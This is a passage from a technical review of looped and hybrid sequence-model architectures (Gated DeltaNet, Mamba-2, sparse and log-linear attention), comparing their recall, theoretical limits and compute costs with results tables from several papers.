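Training began with 8 bits and 8 swaps, and both doubled whenever a model reached 90% accuracy within 100,000 steps. A model that alternated Gated DeltaNet with sliding-window attention reached 32 bits and 32 swaps with up to four repetitions, and 128 of each with eight. Looped full attention stopped at 64 regardless of the number of repetitions. Looped Gated DeltaNet without the window is not among the models that reached 128.

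This is the clearest case in which extra repetitions helped linear-time mixers more than full attention. But it provides little evidence about the storage limit, because even one head's state can easily hold 128 bits. The task is hard because the model must follow the swaps and learn to combine them with a lookup.

Yu and colleagues tested looped Mamba-2 on a chain of lookups, the $k$-hop task from the theory of layer bounds. The model starts at the last letter of a sequence, finds an earlier occurrence of that letter, and moves to the letter just after it. It then repeats this from the new letter. In the sequence C B D A C A, the first hop goes from the final A to the C after the earlier A, and the second goes from that C to the B after the first C.

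With sequences of 256 letters and an alphabet of four, guessing gives 25%. These are the accuracies, each from the best of three training runs:

| Layers × repetitions | 16 hops | 32 hops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 38.3% | 41.1% |
| 1 × 6 | 99.5% | 98.8% |
| 1 × 12 | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| 4 × 1 | 98.0% | 89.4% |
| 12 × 1 | 99.95% | 99.9% |

A single repeated layer can thus do nearly as well as 12 different ones. Each "layer" here consists of two Mamba-2 mixers with no feed-forward network (FFN), so six repetitions make 12 passes, fewer than the number of hops. This is consistent with the earlier lower bound for recurrent networks, because the bound on width is less than one for a text this short. The sequence contains only 512 bits, which would fit in 32 numbers at 16-bit precision.

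In another task, the model had to evaluate an arithmetic expression modulo 23 without writing down intermediate results. On expressions with 24 operations, a model with four Mamba-2 layers got 7.5% right. Repeating those layers six times raised this to 99.4%, while a model with 24 different layers got 37.5%.

The unlooped model could have matched the looped one if its layers had learned the same repeating pattern of weights, so its low score must be a failure of training. Sharing the weights seems to help training find a procedure that the model can apply repeatedly. This advantage of looping is separate from any ability to make up for missing comparisons.

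### Does looping give each token a richer update?

Deng and colleagues explain the benefit for delta-rule mixers with the theorem discussed earlier. The theorem treats a token's updates from $T$ repetitions as if they all acted on the same state, and so combines them into one update of rank up to $T$. From this they conclude that one looped layer with $n-1$ repetitions can follow any reordering of $n$ items.

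The theorem fits *DeltaProduct* (2025), a linear-attention model that updates a single state several times for each token, whereas each repetition in a looped model has its own state. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) state this explicitly for their Gated DeltaNet models in *Allocating Recurrent Compute in Looped Language Models*, and the looped Mamba-2 models of Yu and colleagues work the same way.

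A state of two numbers shows the difference. With a write strength of 2 and no new value to store, a delta-rule update reflects the state. The key (1, 0) flips the sign of the first number, and the key $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$ swaps the two numbers. Suppose every token triggers the sign flip as its first update and the swap as its second, and that all states start at (3, 5):

| Tokens read | One state, both updates | Looped, first repetition | Looped, second repetition |
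|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 5) | (3, 5) | (3, 5) |
| 1 | (5, −3) | (−3, 5) | (5, 3) |
| 2 | (−3, −5) | (3, 5) | (3, 5) |
| 3 | (−5, 3) | (−3, 5) | (5, 3) |
| 4 | (3, 5) | (3, 5) | (3, 5) |

Together the two updates make a quarter turn, so the single state returns to its starting point only after four tokens and can count tokens modulo 4. Each of the looped states returns after two tokens, so even together they show only whether the count is odd or even.

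A looped model can still count modulo 4, but it has to do so differently. The first repetition computes at each position whether the count so far is odd or even. The second repetition can then change its state only when the count becomes even, which happens at every second token, much as we carry a digit when adding. Together, the two states go through four combinations before repeating.

The theorem doesn't describe that process, so we can't use it to work out how many repetitions a given task needs. DeltaProduct provides the richer update itself while keeping only one state in memory.

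### Repeating only the mixer

The argument for recurrence is about what the mixer can do, but most looped models repeat the FFN too. Lin and colleagues tested whether repeating the FFN is necessary. Their model, MixerLoop, applies the Gated DeltaNet mixer four times in each layer and then the FFN once. They compared it with an unlooped model and with one that repeats the entire stack four times, as Deng and colleagues' models do.

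All the models trained on 10 billion tokens. Their CORE score is an average over 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is the level of a simple baseline such as guessing and 100 is perfect:

| Parameters | Unlooped | Mixer repeated | Whole stack repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 million | 1.39 | 1.72 | 1.49 |
| 100 million | 8.94 | 11.24 | 10.89 |

The scores at 13 million parameters are averages over three training runs, but they are all close to chance. At 100 million, each model was trained only once, and the ranking depends on a single task, CommonsenseQA. All three models scored below the baseline on it, with −1.5 for MixerLoop and −30.6 for the model that repeats the whole stack. Without that task, the averages would be 10.5, 11.8 and 12.9, and the model that repeats the whole stack would rank first.

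The evidence for better recall is again weak. On SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase from a given passage, the unlooped 100-million-parameter model scored 7.1, higher than MixerLoop (4.7) and the fully looped model (5.0). All three scored zero on a copying task. On a task with nested brackets, MixerLoop scored 17.2, the unlooped model 12.8 and the fully looped model 9.3. But a later MixerLoop model with 450 million parameters scored only 3.2 on the same task, so these individual results are not very reliable.

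The saving in computation is easier to establish. In these models, the matrix multiplications in one FFN take about 1.37 times as much computation as those in one mixer. If one mixer takes 1 unit, a layer takes 2.37 units without looping, 5.37 in MixerLoop and 9.48 with full looping. MixerLoop therefore uses 43% less computation than full looping, but 2.3 times as much as the unlooped model.

MixerLoop's results also suggest that these models don't learn anything like the sweep, in which an FFN compares the newly delivered tokens after every pass. MixerLoop has no FFN between its four passes, only the simpler nonlinear steps inside the mixer, yet at 13 million parameters it finished training with nearly the same loss as the fully looped model. This isn't a clean test, because the two designs also differ in how they initialize their weights and in the order in which they run the layers.

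Lin and colleagues compared their 450-million-parameter model with results from other papers. It averaged 55.6 on six benchmarks, close to the 56.5 of Deng and colleagues' smaller looped Gated DeltaNet. That model is listed above as having 0.6 billion parameters, but its code implies about 450 million. An unlooped Gated DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 59.2 after training on the same number of tokens. Running the smaller model's layers four times takes roughly as much computation as running the larger model once. This rough comparison therefore agrees with Yu and colleagues' finding that different layers are better than repeated ones when computation is limited.

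On some hardware, extra mixer passes take no additional time. Lin and colleagues ran their 13-million-parameter models on a small programmable chip that generates one token at a time. Loading a layer's FFN weights from memory took about 253 microseconds, but computing with them took only 63. That left 190 microseconds, enough for three extra mixer passes at about 59 each, with the mixer's weights already on the chip. The unlooped model and MixerLoop both generated about 152 tokens per second. Faster memory leaves less waiting time for extra passes, so the advantage shrinks.

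### Cutting repetitions short

To find out whether later passes matter, Lin and colleagues removed passes from every layer of their trained 100-million-parameter MixerLoop model. Its perplexity rose from about 13 with all four passes to 15 with three, 31 with two, and 151 with one.

The fourth pass clearly contributes to this model's predictions. But the test exaggerates what repetition adds, because the model was trained only with four passes and never had to make predictions after one. Yu and colleagues also found that cutting repetitions from a trained model badly damages its predictions. But when they trained a separate 140-million-parameter Mamba-2 model for each number of repetitions, the differences were modest, with a perplexity of 15.80 for one repetition, 15.41 for two and 14.68 for four.

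Yu and colleagues trained a small gate to control when each token stops, so that a model could vary its number of repetitions. They found a problem specific to recurrent mixers. A token that stops after the first repetition doesn't write to the states of later repetitions, so later tokens that continue can't read it from those states. In their 370-million-parameter model, skipping these writes could raise perplexity from about 12 to nearly 600.

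They largely fixed this by training the model further with such gaps in its states. It then averaged about two repetitions per token and had a perplexity of 12.30, compared with 12.06 for four repetitions and 12.72 for an unlooped model. At 140 million parameters, however, the model with early stopping had a perplexity of 16.45, worse than the unlooped model's 15.80.

Skipping repetitions saved time, but only when there was enough work to keep the chip busy. There was no speedup with one text at a time, but with 64 at once, the 370-million-parameter model processed its input up to 1.8 times as fast.

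### A tiny model for grid puzzles

The Tiny Recursive Model, which has about 7 million parameters, solves puzzles by applying one network many times to its own hidden vectors. Its original version uses full attention. In *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid*, Wang and Reid (2026) replaced the network's Transformer blocks with a sequence of two Mamba-2 mixers, one attention mixer and an FFN, while keeping the number of parameters almost the same.

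They tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of 400 puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and apply it to a new grid. With two guesses per puzzle, the Mamba-2 version scored 45.88% and the original 43.88%, a difference of about eight puzzles. With one guess, the original scored slightly higher, 40.75% to 40.50%. The Mamba-2 version proposed a wider range of answers, which helps when the solver has more guesses.

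Results on other puzzles were mixed. On hard Sudoku, the Mamba-2 version got 66.5% right and the original got 72.2%. On mazes, the Mamba-2 version scored 80.6% and the original 60.8%, but accuracy varied between 6% and 85% during training, so the final score depends heavily on when training stopped.

Every repetition in this experiment includes some full attention, so the experiment can't show that repetition replaces it. Wang and Reid kept full attention because Mamba-2 processes tokens in only one direction, while in a grid puzzle any cell may depend on any other. They did not try Mamba-2 alone, but they tested a version that replaced attention with a fixed learned mixing of all positions. That version scored only 32.1% on ARC-AGI-1 and failed every maze, despite having nearly twice as many parameters.

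### Reading the input twice

A model can also repeat the text itself. Unlike looping a causal block, this lets the model reread a document after seeing the question. Rereading matters most when the state is small, because the question shows which facts to store. *Just read twice* (Arora et al., 2024), the source of the earlier bound for repeated prompts, tested the effect of input order on a task where the model read two sets of up to 1,024 tokens, one after the other, and had to name the element they shared. Causal models did better when the shorter set came first, especially if their states were small. Models that could read the input in both directions depended less on the order.

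They then took language models that others had trained and gave them each document and question twice in a row. Scores on six recall tasks rose by an average of 11.0 points across 16 models. Arora and colleagues describe all 16 as recurrent, but their results include two Transformers. The 14 recurrent models gained 11.3 points on average, and the Transformers gained 9.3.

| Model, 1.3 billion parameters, 50 billion training tokens | Read once | Read twice |
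|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 47.8 | 57.8 |
| Based | 40.3 | 51.8 |
| Mamba | 34.7 | 46.5 |

Transformers gain nearly as much from a second reading, so a shortage of memory can't be the whole explanation. Mamba's gap to the Transformer shrank only from 13.1 points to 11.3. A Transformer keeps every token, but on the first reading it too has to process the document before it knows the question. On the second reading, it can form hidden vectors for the document that take the question into account.

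Four repetitions improved Gated DeltaNet by about 1.7 points on these same six tasks. The two gains aren't directly comparable because the models and the form of the questions differ, but reading twice gained several times as many points, with at most about half the extra passes through the layers and no new training.

Arora and colleagues also built a recurrent model that reads the prompt in both directions and then writes its answer from left to right. Like reading the prompt twice, this lets the question influence what the model stores from the document, but without repeating the text. It improved average scores by 13.7 points at 360 million parameters and 6.9 points at 1.3 billion, reaching 99% and 96% of a Transformer's quality, respectively.

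## Is repetition a better remedy than adding some full attention?

Adding some full attention is the better remedy for recalling details from a text. Hybrid models, which keep full attention in some of their layers, recall far more than purely linear models that repeat their layers. On texts of up to tens of thousands of tokens, a hybrid also takes less computation than four repetitions. The main advantage of repetition is that the model's memory doesn't grow with the length of the text. A model can also use both remedies by repeating a hybrid block.

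### Chained lookups in reverse order

Ye and colleagues' main theorem is about whether linear layers can make up for missing full-attention layers. The task is a chain of $L$ lookups. The input contains tables $z_1, \dots, z_L$, a starting number $z_0$ and a query $w = (w_1, \dots, w_{L-1})$, and the model must compute $i_L$ from

$$i_1 = z_1(z_0), \qquad i_{\ell+1} = z_{\ell+1}(w_\ell, i_\ell).$$

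The tables come in reverse order, from $z_L$ to $z_1$, followed by the starting number and then the query.

For $L = 2$, suppose the second table has the row 3, 1 for $w = 1$ and the row 2, 4 for $w = 2$. The first table is 2, 1. The starting number is 1 and the query is 2. The model reads 3, 1, 2, 4, then 2, 1, then 1, then 2. The first lookup turns 1 into 2. The second lookup takes the second entry of the row for $w = 2$, so the answer is 4.

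In the chains of lookups discussed earlier, the starting number came first, so each layer needed a state of only one number. Here, a recurrent model has to store each table before it can determine which entry it will need. The late query makes the task hard for full attention too. Tokens in the first table can attend to the second table, but they can't combine the two in advance because the query that selects the row comes later.

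Full attention with $L+1$ layers can solve the task with a small width. The last token can fetch the starting number in the first layer and one table entry in each later layer. A hybrid with $L-1$ full-attention layers, each followed by $2^{3L^2}$ linear layers, cannot solve it if

$$H d p \le n^{2^{-4L-2}},$$

where $H$ is the number of heads, $d$ is their width, $p$ is the number of bits per number and $n$ is the length of the text. For $L = 2$, this means that one full-attention layer and 4,096 linear layers can't do what three full-attention layers can. The theorem covers every linear mixer with a recurrent state, and because it allows any weights, it also covers repeated layers.

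Chen, Peng and Wu had already proved that $L$ full-attention layers alone are too few. Ye and colleagues' proof covers a slightly stronger case than their theorem states, where the hybrid has $L$ full-attention layers and the same huge number of linear layers after each one except the first. So in this setting, those linear layers can't make up for even one missing full-attention layer.

### Why thousands of linear layers don't help

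The proof assigns each table, the starting number and the query to a different player. In a full-attention layer, each player receives a reply of $2Hdp$ bits from every player earlier in the text, for every token it holds. In a linear layer, each player passes a single state of $Hd(d+1)p$ bits to the next, however many tokens it holds.

Ye and colleagues then narrow down the possible inputs one full-attention layer at a time. Since the number of possible messages is limited, many different tables must produce the same messages. They keep a large group of these tables and discard the rest, while ensuring that the intermediate result $i_{L-1}$ can still take many values. In the end, the player with the query has received identical messages for many versions of the last table, so it gives the same answer for all of them. But some of these versions differ at an entry that the chain can still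 reach, so the answer is wrong for at least one.

Each linear layer adds only a fixed number of bits to this count, as in the permutation bound, and the tables are so large that even $2^{3L^2}$ layers add too few. The theorem doesn't rule out repetition in general, because $2^{3L^2}$ doesn't grow with the length of the text. If the number of linear passes grew in proportion to that length, the sweep could supply the missing lookups.

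The theorem doesn't restrict real models either. With eight heads of width 64 and 16-bit numbers, $Hdp$ is 8,192. For $L = 2$, the exponent in the condition is 1/1,024, so the theorem applies only to texts whose length in tokens has at least 4,008 digits.

Eitan, Yehudai and Maron (2026) give a bound with a much larger exponent in *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval*. The task is to compute $f_1(f_2(x))$ after reading the table of $f_1$, the table of $f_2$ and then $x$, where each table has $n$ entries. They conclude that if a model has one full-attention layer, with any number of recurrent layers before and after it, the product of its width, depth and precision must be at least of order $\sqrt{n}$.

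The exact formula leaves out the recurrent layers before the full-attention layer. This can't be right, because enough of those layers could solve the task without any attention. Each of the first $n$ layers could pass one entry of $f_2$ to the last token, which would keep only the entry it needs, and the next $n$ layers could do the same for $f_1$. If the formula counts every layer, it gives a minimum number of passes, because the states of all passes must total at least about $\sqrt{n}$ bits. This requirement is still weak. If the unknown constant is 1, a single 65,536-bit state meets it for tables of up to about 4 billion entries.

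### What large models use

Kimi Linear has three layers of Kimi Delta Attention for every layer of full attention. *Debunking claims about subquadratic attention* quotes its developers' explanation that pure linear attention has trouble with "precise memory retrieval and exact copying". Of the ratios they tried, 3:1 gave the best balance of quality and speed. The same paper points out that the model still takes quadratic time, because a quarter of its layers do. But at a million tokens, its cache of keys and values is about a quarter the size it would be with full attention in every layer, and it generates text up to 6.3 times as fast. The speedup can exceed four because smaller caches leave room to process more texts at once.

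Many other developers have made similar choices. *SpectralShift* (2026) lists MiniMax-01, Nemotron-H and Qwen3.5 among the models that use linear attention in hybrids. Eitan and colleagues add Kimi K3, Nemotron 3 Ultra and OLMo Hybrid, as well as Gemma 3, whose linear-time layers use a sliding window. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model that combines Kimi Delta Attention with full attention in a 3:1 ratio. Its developers chose Kimi Delta Attention after comparing it with Gated DeltaNet in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. Kimi Delta Attention lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised scores on educational tasks and information extraction by 2 to 4 points, so the choice of linear mixer still matters when some layers have full attention.

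The linear layers in a hybrid save computation, but they also contribute to retrieval. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that they help build the query that full attention then uses to look something up. This division of labor appears with both Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2. For example, if a question refers to "the second company mentioned above", linear layers might identify the company before full attention retrieves the details.

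According to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, MiniMax instead returned to full attention for M2, a model with 62 layers and 229.9 billion parameters, after using linear attention in MiniMax-01. MiniMax (2025) wrote that efficient attention "still has some way to go" before it clearly beats full attention in production. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reports that the more efficient alternatives had damaged M2's multi-hop reasoning, its ability to connect clues from different parts of a long document. The theorems about chained lookups describe this kind of task, but they apply only to far larger inputs.

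### How much attention a looped model needs

Deng and colleagues tested hybrids inside a loop. They trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with four repetitions and varied the share of full-attention layers among the Gated DeltaNet layers:

| Full attention : Gated DeltaNet | Perplexity | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Only full attention | 9.87 | 59.3 |
| 1:1 | 9.41 | 60.9 |
| 1:4 | 9.31 | 61.4 |
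| 1:6 | 9.36 | 61.1 |
| 1:12 | 9.74 | 59.5 |
| Only Gated DeltaNet | 10.02 | 58.4 |

The best ratio is 1:4, but 1:1 and 1:6 are close enough that another training run might change the order. The sweep measured perplexity and general benchmarks, not retrieval, so it doesn't establish Deng and colleagues' claim that 1:4 is the smallest share of full attention that still recovers full retrieval quality. The main results table gives different figures for the 1:4 model, a perplexity of 9.12 and an average of 62.9, but the model does better than both pure models in either table.

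The position of the full-attention layers matters too. At a 1:4 ratio, spreading them evenly gave a perplexity of 9.31, compared with 9.45 when they were all at the bottom of the stack and 9.53 when they were all at the top. Deng and colleagues also tried using full attention in only one of the four repetitions and sliding windows in the other three. Perplexity was slightly worse, at 9.36 when full attention came first and 9.42 when it came last.

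The effect on recall was much larger. The table shows the average over the six document tasks from the earlier looping experiments, and the accuracy in the hardest test of finding a fact in 4,096 tokens. All the models make four repetitions:

| Mixers | Document tasks | Finding a fact |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 37.5 | 35.8% |
| Full attention | 49.0 | 0% |
| Gated DeltaNet and full attention | 49.3 | 63.7% |
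| Gated DeltaNet and sparse attention | 48.1 | 60.3% |

Adding full attention to looped Gated DeltaNet raised its document score by about 12 points, whereas looping had raised it by only 1.7. The paper gives the share of layers with full attention as one in five in its text but one in two in the table's caption. The experiment also didn't include an unlooped model with some full attention, so it doesn't show how much looping adds to such a model.

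Converting an existing model is another option. Deng and colleagues kept full attention in a quarter of the layers of Ouro-1.4B, a looped model, and replaced it with Gated DeltaNet in the rest. They trained the new model to imitate the original on about 1.3 billion tokens, and it kept most of the original's performance. The converted model's ability to find one fact among several similar ones benefited most from training it to match the original after every repetition, not just the last.

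### Sharing the cache between repetitions

Licakova, Schmidinger and colleagues (2026), in *Architectures and KV Replay for Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, built a looped hybrid with 24 layers and four repetitions. They varied the spacing of the full-attention layers and filled the other positions with either Gated DeltaNet or mLSTM, another gated mixer with a matrix state. These are the perplexities after training on 5 billion tokens:

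| Full attention in every | mLSTM | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd layer | 57.4 | 30.8 |
| 3rd layer | 52.0 | 30.7 |
| 4th layer | 48.7 | 30.2 |
| 6th layer | 52.5 | 30.0 |
| 8th layer | 105.1 | – |
| 12th layer | 115.1 | – |

The model got much worse with mLSTM when full attention became rare, but with Gated DeltaNet the spacing of the full-attention layers made little difference up to every sixth layer. For comparison, an ordinary Transformer had a perplexity of 36.0, and one with six repetitions had 31.2.

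These comparisons are biased toward the hybrids, and probably toward wider spacing. Each repetition has its own linear mixers, so the hybrids have at least 965 million parameters, compared with 406 million for the Transformers. Models with wider spacing have more linear mixers, and the extra weights may make up for the missing attention. Licakova and colleagues also trained each model only once.

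The same paper has a different remedy for the memory cost of looped full attention, called KV replay. Only some repetitions store new keys and values, while the others compute new queries but reuse the most recently stored keys and values. When two of six repetitions store new entries, the cache shrinks from 576 to 192 kibibytes per token. The perplexity was 31.1, almost the same as with six separate caches. But the model has to be trained with replay. When Licakova and colleagues applied it to a model trained with separate caches, the perplexity rose to 180.

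Replay preserves much of what a chain of lookups needs, because each step requires a new query but the tables stay the same, so the old keys and values still work. It works less well when later tokens need information that earlier tokens gained in the previous repetition. Replay also leaves the number of comparisons unchanged, because every repetition still scores each token against all the earlier ones.

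### Log-linear attention

Log-linear attention lets the memory grow slowly instead of keeping it fixed. Guo and colleagues divide the earlier tokens into buckets whose sizes are powers of two, with small buckets for recent tokens and large ones for distant tokens. Each bucket has its own linear-attention state, and the current token determines how much weight each state gets. The number of states grows with the logarithm of the sequence length $n$, so training takes time proportional to $n \log n$.

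After 10,000 tokens, the buckets hold 8,192, 1,024, 512, 256 and 16 tokens, from oldest to newest, so most of the text still shares one state, which fits the results. When a 4,096-token text contained several similar facts, the log-linear version of Gated DeltaNet found the right one 49.4% of the time and the original 23.0%. At 16,384 tokens, the scores were 10.2% and 5.2%, while full attention scored at least 61.4%. Ye and colleagues prove that log-linear attention has nearly the same limit as linear attention, because the total size of its states must still grow in proportion to the number of items.

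### Sparse attention

Sparse attention keeps every token but reads only some of them. In one common form, the model divides the text into blocks of $B$ tokens and compresses each block into a summary vector. Each query scores the summaries and reads only the $k$ best-matching blocks in full. Ye and colleagues prove that a single layer of this kind can solve 2-Sum, the task of finding a partner in a list of numbers, only if $Hdp$ is at least of order $B \log n$; full attention needs only about $\log n$.

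Each summary must identify the full set of numbers in its block. Suppose instead that two different sets of $B$ numbers had the same summary, and only the first set contained the partner. If every block contained one of these two sets, all the summaries would be identical and could not guide the model's choice of blocks. The model might select $k$ blocks without the partner, and it could not tell whether any other block contained it.

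For blocks of 64 numbers below 10,000, that takes about 554 bits. A vector with 64 entries of 16 bits each holds 1,024 bits, so at this size the bound doesn't rule out even one head of ordinary width.

It also has little force against DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which selects individual tokens. A small "indexer" scores every earlier token, and attention is then computed over only the 2,048 with the highest scores. Deng and colleagues use this as the sparse mixer in their hybrid, which they describe as running in linear time. But as *Debunking claims about subquadratic attention* explains, the indexer still scores every pair, using about an eighth of the theoretical compute of DeepSeek's usual attention. The model also has to keep its full cache, because any token may be among the top 2,048 for a later query.

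### Following links between tokens

In an ordinary hybrid, linear layers can't use the keys and values that the full-attention layer has stored. Eitan and colleagues make this possible with multi-hop retrieval. Their full-attention layer records links from each token to the earlier tokens that score highest for it. Later layers can read those tokens, then the tokens they link to, and so on for $m$ hops. For a fixed number of hops and links, this retrieval takes constant time per token, and all the layers share one cache.

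In function composition, each table entry can link to the entry it points to in the next table. Eitan and colleagues prove that one such block can compose $m$ functions with a fixed width and about $\log n$ bits per number. With only $m$ hops, composing $m+1$ functions requires a size of order $n^{1/(m+1)}$.

They tested this on random tables with 25 to 30 entries. Each model had one full-attention layer followed by four layers of another kind. The table gives the average accuracy over three training runs, where guessing would score just under 4%:

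| Layers after full attention | 1 lookup | 2 lookups | 3 lookups | 4 lookups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 100.0% | 57.8% | 15.0% | 8.8% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 82.1% | 25.6% | 13.9% | 8.0% |
| Sliding window of 32 tokens | 100.0% | 85.2% | 59.9% | 3.7% |
| Retrieval with 2 hops | 100.0% | 99.3% | 30.3% | 3.7% |
| Retrieval with 4 hops | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Four linear layers rarely learned to perform the later lookups, although a table of 30 entries contains only about 150 bits. The $\sqrt{n}$ bound is too weak to explain the low scores at this size, so they probably come from training.

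The model selects each token's links when it processes that token, before it processes the rest of the text. In Ye and colleagues' task, the correct link depends on the query at the end, so following links selected earlier would not usually lead to the answer. A second full-attention layer, or a second repetition of the first, can select new links for the last token after the model has processed the query.

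### Comparing the costs

The table compares the remedies for a text of $n$ tokens, with all widths fixed. $T$ is the number of repetitions.

| Remedy | Time | Memory while generating | What a token can compare itself with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated linear attention | $Tn$ | $T$ fixed states | Whatever the $T$ states have kept |
| Hybrid, one full-attention layer in four | $n^2$, a quarter of the full-attention cost | $n$, a quarter of the full cache | Every earlier token, once per full-attention layer |
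| Repeated hybrid | $Tn^2$ | $Tn$, less with a shared cache | Every earlier token, $T$ times as often |
| Log-linear attention | $n \log n$ | About $\log n$ states | Recent tokens in detail, distant ones through a shared state |
| Block-sparse attention | $n^2/B$ | $n$ | Every block's summary and the tokens in $k$ blocks |
| Token-sparse attention | $n^2$, with a small constant | $n$ | The highest-scoring tokens |
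| Multi-hop retrieval | $n^2$ for one layer, $n$ for the others | $n$, shared by the layers | Every earlier token once, then linked tokens |

When $T$ is fixed, the computation for repetition grows more slowly with sequence length than the computation for a hybrid with some full attention, but repetition takes more computation on shorter sequences. With blocks of the original Transformer's dimensions, a hybrid with one full-attention layer in four takes 1.4 times as much computation as a purely linear model at 10,000 tokens, 5 times as much at 100,000 and 41 times as much at a million. Four repetitions of the linear model take 4 times as much at any length, so the hybrid takes less computation up to about 75,000 tokens. In wider models, the rest of the block takes more computation, so the crossover comes later, at about 300,000 tokens for vectors of width 2,048.

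Repetition starts to need less memory than the hybrid much earlier, after about 400 tokens. For every four layers of the smaller model, four repetitions of linear attention store about 524,000 numbers, while the hybrid stores about 98,000 plus another 1,024 for every token. At 75,000 tokens, the hybrid needs nearly 150 times as much memory as repetition.
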